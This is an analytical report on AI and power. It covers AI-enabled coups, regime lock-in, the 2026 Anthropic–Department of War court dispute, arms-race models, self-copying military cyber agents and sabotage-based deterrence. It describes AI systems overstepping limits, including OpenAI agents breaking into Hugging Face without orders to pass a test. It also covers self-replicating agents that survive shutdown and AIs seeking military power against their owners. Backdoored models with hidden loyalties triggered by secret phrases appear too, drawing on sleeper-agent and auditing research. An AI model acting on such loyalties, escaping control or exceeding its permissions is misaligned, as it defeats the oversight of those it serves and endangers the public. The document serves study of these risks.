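Automating armed forces does not necessarily make them more obedient to someone plotting a coup. If every unit runs on copies of one model, they will probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. Whoever trained the model will have made that decision long before the coup. A model that reliably refused to help with coups could be a stronger safeguard than any human army, but one that obeyed whoever held the top office would be no safeguard.

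Such a model would also have to recognise a coup. The Soviet plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice-president had taken over, which the constitution allowed if the president could not serve. Soldiers in Moscow could see the crowd and listen to Yeltsin, but an AI system might have only the information its commanders chose to give it.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

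Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. The most straightforward is to build AI forces that are openly loyal to one leader. A president could argue that military systems must obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds like the ordinary chain of command. But soldiers also swear to uphold a constitution or obey the law. If engineers leave out that duty, the president can later order the systems to arrest the legislature without having to persuade anyone.

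The leader would not need to automate the whole army. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. A moderate number of loyal machines might therefore be enough if they could seize the capital quickly and the remaining soldiers believed resistance was hopeless. Automating the civil service would remove another obstacle, because a new government also needs people to collect taxes, run the courts and pay its supporters.

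AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone involved in building a model could train it to behave normally until a particular person needed its help. The army would believe that the system obeyed its commanders, and might use it for years before finding out otherwise.

The last way is through exclusive access to advanced capabilities. An AI company or a government project might have systems better than any human expert at strategy, hacking and weapons design, months before anybody else had anything comparable. Its leaders could then set huge numbers of copies to work planning a takeover, while the officials responsible for stopping them had only human advisers or older models. The leaders would not need a loyal army at the start, since the copies might take control of one by hacking or design new weapons.

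Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parties. Their paper analyzes possible routes to a coup but does not test whether AI could replace an army. The route that relies on openly loyal forces depends least on speculative technology, but it still needs machines that can hold a city without human soldiers, and nobody has built such machines yet.

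### From a coup to a permanent regime

Most coups, even successful ones, have not affected humanity's long-term prospects. The governments they installed eventually fell or changed, usually because of succession, foreign rivals or dissent at home. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released large numbers of prisoners, and Mao's death in 1976 made economic reform possible. The Vietnamese army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. East Germany's security forces let huge protests go ahead in 1989, and the government fell within months.

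A regime would have to deal with all of these dangers to become permanent. If, for illustration, each had a 1 per cent chance of bringing it down in any year, the regime would last about 33 years on average. If an automated police force ended dissent completely, the average would rise to 50 years, and to 100 if the regime also solved the problem of succession. To have an even chance of surviving 1,000 years, it would have to reduce the combined risk below 0.07 per cent a year.

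The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that new technology for surveillance, or for extending a dictator's life, could make totalitarian rule more durable. He thought a world government would be especially dangerous because its subjects would have no freer country to compare theirs with or escape to. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this number involved a lot of guesswork.

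The best-developed argument that AI could make a regime permanent is in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because the founders die and their successors want other things. A digital system need not drift this way, because it can store its goals in many copies, compare the copies and correct errors. It could also interpret the founders' wishes in circumstances they had not foreseen. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that an institution run by such systems could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it the means to defend itself.

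This answers the problem of succession well, and automated police and soldiers might suppress dissent. The argument deals less well with foreign rivals, because it assumes that the major powers have already agreed or that one of them has won. A lasting dictatorship in one country would be terrible for its people, but humanity's prospects would remain as long as other countries stayed free. A coup therefore becomes an existential catastrophe only if the regime also comes to dominate the world. Rivals with nuclear weapons would be hard to conquer, and they would have a strong reason to act before the regime became powerful enough to dominate them.

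In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that AI would solve dictators' problems. People in a dictatorship are afraid to tell the truth, so the ruler hears little bad news. An AI system used to find out what people really think would learn from what frightened people say and do, and may simply confirm the ruler's mistakes. This is a good reason to expect such a regime to make serious errors, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall, since North Korea's government has survived a famine and two successions. More capable systems might also rely less on what people say in public.

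The argument that such a dictatorship would be permanent also depends on solving the control problem. A ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI can no longer use people to check whether the AI is obeying him. If the systems are misaligned, he may have handed power to them, which would also be a catastrophe. Research that makes AI more obedient would make this less likely, but it would also remove one way a dictator might lose power.

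No regime has ever had the technology described in *AGI and Lock-In*, so there is no direct historical test of the claim. The case that AI could make a dictatorship last much longer is fairly strong, but the argument for a permanent one assumes that the AI systems are highly capable and reliably obedient and that the regime has no serious foreign rivals.

### Hidden loyalties and the two questions

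Suppose an engineer trains a military AI system to obey the defence minister if he gives it a secret phrase. The army tests the system, finds nothing wrong and puts it in charge of the capital's defences. One night the minister gives the phrase, and the system arrests the president. The system did the harm the minister wanted, so for him this is misuse. But the army is the system's official operator, and the system disobeyed it, so for the army and everyone else who relied on the system, this is a control failure.

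If the army counts as the operator, the answer to both questions is yes, as with the burglar and the faulty lock, except that here the people exploiting the flaw helped create it. Prosecutors can charge the minister and the engineer, but the army also has to find out whether its other systems contain the same loyalty, which prosecution would not remove.

AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* argues more generally that an outcome need not result from one party's values. In its example, AI systems devote all the universe's resources to thriving businesses because people like Bob, who owns one, knowingly chose this. This looks like misuse by Bob, though the legislators or developers who left the decision to him may have done so by accident. Similarly, in the minister's case, somebody gave one engineer unsupervised access to a military system's training.

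Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically possible and hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only prompt the model did not.

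An army should therefore insist on full access to a model's weights and training data before relying on the model. Even that may not be enough, because the objective in the auditing experiment was fairly simple and the auditors knew there was something to look for. A conspirator would have more reason to hide a loyalty well, and might arrange for it to pass to later models that AI systems help build.

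### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a broader conclusion from cases like these in a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he had done at OpenAI. He proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, he said, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. After that first instruction, the result may look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

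Ngo compared the technical work on misalignment with the work on misuse. Developers need to monitor AI systems to catch misalignment and monitor users to catch misuse, and many of the same tools work for both. A model waiting for a chance to pursue its own goal presents a similar problem to one in which someone has planted a hidden trigger. In both cases, inspectors have to find out which situations would make the model suddenly behave differently.

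For governments, he compared a rogue AI with a concentration of power in human hands. In his view the size and position of the group matter more than whether a person or an AI leads it. A misaligned system on an isolated server is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces. Likewise, biological weapons call for different measures when terrorists have them than when states do. Restricting openly available models may hinder terrorists, but a state can use its own models, and restrictions might deprive defenders of useful tools.

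Ngo suggested the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders might not know who was in charge, and sometimes nobody inside it would either. The term fits the beginning of an AI-enabled coup. A legislature that requires two independent approvals before military AI can operate in the capital makes a takeover harder for both a rogue system and an ambitious general.

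The comparison between a general's coup and a rogue AI system becomes less useful once the authorities have to respond. They can threaten a general with prison or offer him exile, but they would have to shut down a rogue system or change its goals. Arresting the general might end the coup if his systems act only on orders, but not if they pursue goals of their own. Ngo's definition also depends on the word "illegitimately", because armies and elected governments seek power too, so somebody has to decide which uses of power are legitimate.

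### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a disagreement about who should make that decision for military AI reached two American courts. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

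The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department already permitted offensive cyber operations. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

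Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of control risks. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It objected to surveillance mainly because of misuse risks. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so surveillance could be lawful and still harmful. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which would be a control failure.

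The Department held that military decisions belong to the government, within limits set by law. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about authority than about any operation the Department had planned.

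Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the Department's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. The concern is reasonable, since a commander needs to know before a battle what his equipment will do. It would justify choosing another supplier, but Anthropic did not oppose that, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch.

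Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, or force it to provide Claude under a law for essential industries. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formally invoked two separate laws on 3 March. Anthropic went to court in California and Washington on 9 March.

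The California court provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March, and the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that judges should hesitate to manage how the Department obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

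The final rulings also went in opposite directions, largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct creates the risk** | An adversary | Any person |
| **Court and date** | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
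| **Result** | For Anthropic | For the Department, by two votes to one |
| **Status of the designation** | Permanently blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the Department had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude only days before calling the company a threat, and had continued to negotiate with it afterwards. She also accepted that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier.

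The D.C. Circuit found that the Department of War had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, not hostile intent by Anthropic. The Department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

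The evidence of refusals was fairly weak. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. But AI models behave unpredictably. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This unpredictability applies equally to models from the Department's other suppliers, and it supports Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons.

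On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

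Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two the California court described.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

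Both sides agreed that some uses of Claude would be wrong. The Department wanted the law to determine which ones, while Anthropic wanted to add limits where it thought the law or the technology was inadequate. If a president ordered mass surveillance of his opponents, and his lawyers declared it lawful, Claude could do the work under the Department's rule unless a court or Congress stepped in. Anthropic's rule would make the same work a breach of contract, but Anthropic might never find out about it.

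The Department's position is strongest while courts and elections still work. In an AI-enabled coup, the people seizing power would also try to control who interpreted the law, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would offer little protection. The weakness of Anthropic's position is that it gives unelected executives a say in military policy. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes the leaders of AI companies among the people who might try to seize power, so a company's veto cannot be the only safeguard.

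A contract is a weak barrier to a coup, since plotters willing to violate a constitution would also violate a supplier's terms of service. A model that refused illegal orders would be a stronger barrier, but it would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, a danger the D.C. Circuit took seriously. Congress could reduce the conflict by deciding which domestic uses of military AI are lawful and which orders the systems must refuse. Engineers would then have a public standard to build to, which neither the president nor a supplier could change alone.

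## Military competition and military systems that escape control

Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare partly because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough. But if a government waits for a reliable system, its rival may not. Military use can therefore create a control problem that nobody wants, because each side deploys systems before it is sure it can control them.

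### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off between safety and speed, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, using the winning team's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

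A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, the teams are so close in capability that taking more risks can decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance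 when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or total safety if this comes to more than 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader has to consider the second team, which is behind by *Δ*. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. That is worth doing only if *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to catch up. When the gap is small, the leader takes few precautions, however capable both teams are.

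In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the results for all three cases, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | *c*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
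| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/((*n* + 1)*e*); if *µ* ≥ *e*, add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*eµ*ⁿ) |

Suppose two teams compete with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither knows anything about either team's capability, both choose total safety and there is no disaster. If each knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

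| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. In this case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

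Surprisingly, the model's outcome is safest when no team knows where it stands relative to the others. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This doesn't show that arms inspections are dangerous, because teams in the model can respond to information only by adjusting their own precautions, while real governments can also make an agreement and check whether the other side keeps it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

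They suggest lowering the risk by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. Merging has a drawback that the model leaves out, because a single project with no competitor is also in the best position to seize power.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several simplifications in their model. All teams dislike one another equally, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. Enmity cannot exceed 1, which leaves out a government that would rather risk a disaster than see its enemy win. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although an army may find that a weapon it cannot control is of little use in battle.

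The model's assumption of a single finish line is even more doubtful. Lawfare argues that US-Chinese competition has no clear end, because digital technology is easy to copy and a temporary lead brings little reward. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a marathon in which accidents offset gains, so a careful country could come out ahead. If they are right, governments have less reason to skimp on safety than the teams in the model, though a government that believes there is a finish line will still act as if there is one.

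### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

The racing model assigns a probability to disaster but doesn't describe the disaster. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University describe a military one in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks.

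Dubber and Lazar think states will want such agents for two reasons. Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is an effective way to coerce it. A small country that can't afford nuclear weapons could instead set up a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. They expect competition to push states into using these agents before anyone has fully tested them, as the racing model would predict.

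A drone or tank that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare it to an industrial accident. A software agent needs neither, and if it can copy itself to other computers, switching off one copy leaves the rest running. The remaining copies may then be able to replace the lost one. Defenders would have to find every copy and could never be sure they had. Dubber and Lazar think that in the worst case, governments might have to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

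A short calculation shows the difficulty. If defenders find each copy with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that they find all *N* copies is

*d*ᴺ.

When *d* is 99 per cent, they almost always eliminate a single copy, but they eliminate all of 100 copies 37 per cent of the time and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts.

Copies usually share weaknesses, however, so a method that stops one copy will often stop others. In 2017 a security researcher largely stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that had disrupted British hospitals, by registering a web address that the program checked before it did any damage. An agent that could rewrite itself might not keep such a flaw. But it would need much more computing power than WannaCry did, which limits where it could run. Dubber and Lazar admit that an agent spread over distant machines might work slowly and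 have trouble coordinating, but they expect well-funded states to solve these problems within a few years.

Dubber and Lazar also discuss three objections. The first is that autonomous agents break down in unfamiliar situations. They reply that computer networks follow published rules, so an agent has less to interpret there than a robot has on a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, another program from 2017, together did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. The second objection is that defenders would notice such large programs moving around. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-known companies without being caught in time. The third is that states could ban these agents. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban, because a state that shows them its cyber weapons also reveals the flaws those weapons rely on, which the other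 side can then repair.

The NotPetya malware is a useful precedent for military systems escaping control because a military appears to have made it. The American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces, which denied responsibility. The attack began in Ukraine but spread around the world and hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. If the attribution is right, the damage in Ukraine came from misuse, and the damage to Rosneft presumably came from a control failure. NotPetya had no goals of its own, so a military program can escape its operator's control without being intelligent.

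Since Dubber and Lazar wrote their paper, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without orders, which weakens the objection that such systems are too fragile. But OpenAI could still switch those agents off. Dubber and Lazar argue only that an agent able to survive a shutdown attempt is feasible.

### What safety researchers and military ethicists overlooked

Dubber and Lazar think two groups of researchers should have seen this danger. They complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control too vaguely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, for instance, lists concrete ways people could misuse AI, but in their reading, its account of loss of control includes little beyond deception by a superintelligence. They argue that a government shown only that catastrophe is conceivable has nothing specific to do, and may even conclude that it can wait for clearer signs.

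According to Dubber and Lazar, military ethicists have the opposite fault. They have studied real weapons closely, but mostly ask who is responsible when a robot kills unlawfully, whether a machine could respect the laws of war better than a soldier, and whether distance makes killing easier. These questions concern physical weapons that work more or less as planned. The main exception is research on AI in nuclear forces and biological weapons.

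The complaint is fair to much of the earlier writing. It also explains why researchers in both fields neglected the danger, since those in one were focused on superintelligence and those in the other on drones. The paper that makes the complaint is much more specific about how an agent might persist than about how many people it might kill.

This makes it hard to say how large the catastrophe would be. Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers events of low or unknown probability that cause enormous losses. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of such losses. It killed roughly 230,000 people, fewer than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe.

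Long failures of power and water in several countries at once could kill more than a million people, because hospitals, pumps and food deliveries depend on electricity. Extinction is much less plausible, since hundreds of millions of people already live without reliable electricity and engineers can run some equipment by hand. A lasting loss of control over one system need not be an existential catastrophe, because an agent might survive on the internet indefinitely without doing permanent harm to humanity's prospects. To cause such a catastrophe, the agent would have to keep people from rebuilding or help start a war that did the lasting damage. Military cyber agents are a risk factor for existential catastrophe because a blackout during a crisis could start such a war.

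Dubber and Lazar propose fairly ordinary remedies. They want operators to separate critical networks from one another, keep manual controls and paper records, and practise recovering without computers. They also urge governments not to give such agents to allied militias or criminal groups. Manual controls protect a waterworks equally well whether the attacker is a foreign army or an agent that nobody commands.

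### When an AI wants an army

An army might lose control of a weapon, but an AI system might also acquire weapons because they help with some other goal. Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* adds military power to the list of things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money and computing power. In the chapter, a system improves itself until it is superintelligent. If its goals concern the whole Earth, they will conflict with the goals of people and other systems, so the system will seek the means to defeat them.

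Turchin and Denkenberger name several possible enemies of an AI system. Its owners could switch it off, states could attack it, and other teams could build a rival AI. Another AI might already exist, or the system might prepare for one that could appear later. A benevolent system would have the same problem, since it could not protect people everywhere without the power to stop whoever threatened them. They compare this with Soviet communism, which promised working people a better life but spent much of its wealth on the Cold War.

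The argument depends first on the goal having no limit in space or time. A system that designs one bridge and then stops has little use for an army. But Turchin and Denkenberger also include systems whose goals include existing for a long time, and a system can use extreme methods even for a modest goal. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company to pass a test, though they gained nothing close to military power from it.

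The system must also face rivals of comparable strength. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time during a year, only about eight hours would separate the first from the second. They concede that most existing teams were working on narrow AI. With ten serious teams, the average gap would be about a month, and it is unclear how far a self-improving system could get in that time. The leader would pull away if each improvement made the next one easier, but the others would catch up if improvements became harder.

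These two possibilities create a difficulty for the chapter's claim that a system bent on world domination will militarise. A system that quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else has little need for an army, while one with strong rivals has reasons to bargain, because it might lose a war. Turchin and Denkenberger avoid part of the difficulty by defining militarisation broadly, as creating the means to kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. A superintelligence that quietly disarmed every country would count. This breadth makes the claim nearly true by definition, and of little help in predicting whether such a system would use missiles, hacking or persuasion.

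In their chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI project that cooperates with a military to have an early advantage over civilian projects, and they worry that a defence setting would distort the system's values. If such a system were misaligned, it would not have to build or steal weapons, because military competition would already have led its operators to connect it to them.

### Deterring a rival with sabotage

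States might try to prevent a dangerous AI race by threatening to stop one another, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage a project that came too close to superintelligence, because a country with sole control of it could dominate all the others, and a superintelligence nobody controlled would threaten everyone. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

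The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The clearest danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

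Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. The threat of sabotage changes the incentives in the racing game, because a team that cuts back on safety to get ahead may lose its project. MAIM also depends on each side knowing roughly how much progress the other has made.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is possible. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop. Progress might also come too fast for a response, and it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to copy it,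 so observation could raise tensions.

Arnold distinguishes two possible mistakes. A government might see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service and attack a project that does not exist, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. Suppose an attack costs *C*, including retaliation, and certainly works, while letting the rival succeed costs *L*. If the government thinks the rival is about to succeed with probability *p*, attacking looks worthwhile when

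*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a government considers domination by a rival 100 times as bad as the consequences of attacking that rival, it needs to believe the chance of domination is only just over 1 per cent for an attack to seem justified. Each side can work out that the other may reason this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND make a different criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue, as quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. A determined government may therefore carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can still push such a government towards safer methods, and that protecting a project from attack would take time and money. This is plausible, but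 it means MAIM might slow a race without preventing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would have reasons to spy on and sabotage one another without any doctrine, and agreed limits might make this less chaotic. They are right that the temptation exists anyway. But they hope governments will come to see sabotage as more acceptable, and that could also lead to more attacks based on mistaken evidence.

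Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Nobody has observed an intelligence recursion, so a government would have to choose its response without knowing which estimate is right.

MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. Two nuclear powers would then threaten each other's territory over a computing project. Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models.

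Other RAND work looks for ways to make an attack unnecessary. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr treats the threat of sabotage as a threat of preventive war, and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's lead instead of having to prevent it. Resilience makes *L* smaller in the inequality. If domination looked only five times as bad as the consequences of an attack, the government would need a suspicion of more than 20 per cent. It is unclear whether any country could be resilient against a hostile superintelligence, but resilience would help against weaker systems.

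### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the racing model, companies could all be safer if they agreed to leave the equilibrium together, but each would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement. An outside auditor might catch a company that did so. Chinese companies did not sign, so the accord does little about the rivalry with China, which worries the American government most.

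The US and Chinese governments have been trying to talk about that rivalry for several years. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see American proposals for limits "as being a trap". The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. In spring 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments, and officials began discussing an emergency channel.

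Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI at their September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official statements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised talks on risks and benefits, a further exchange by or in November, and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

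The announcement did not define what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Such cases already cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

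In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the alert channel as under development.

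The channel would not stop either country from racing, and a government can share only what it knows. Triolo points out that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Even with a reporting law, a warning could come far too late in a military crisis, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

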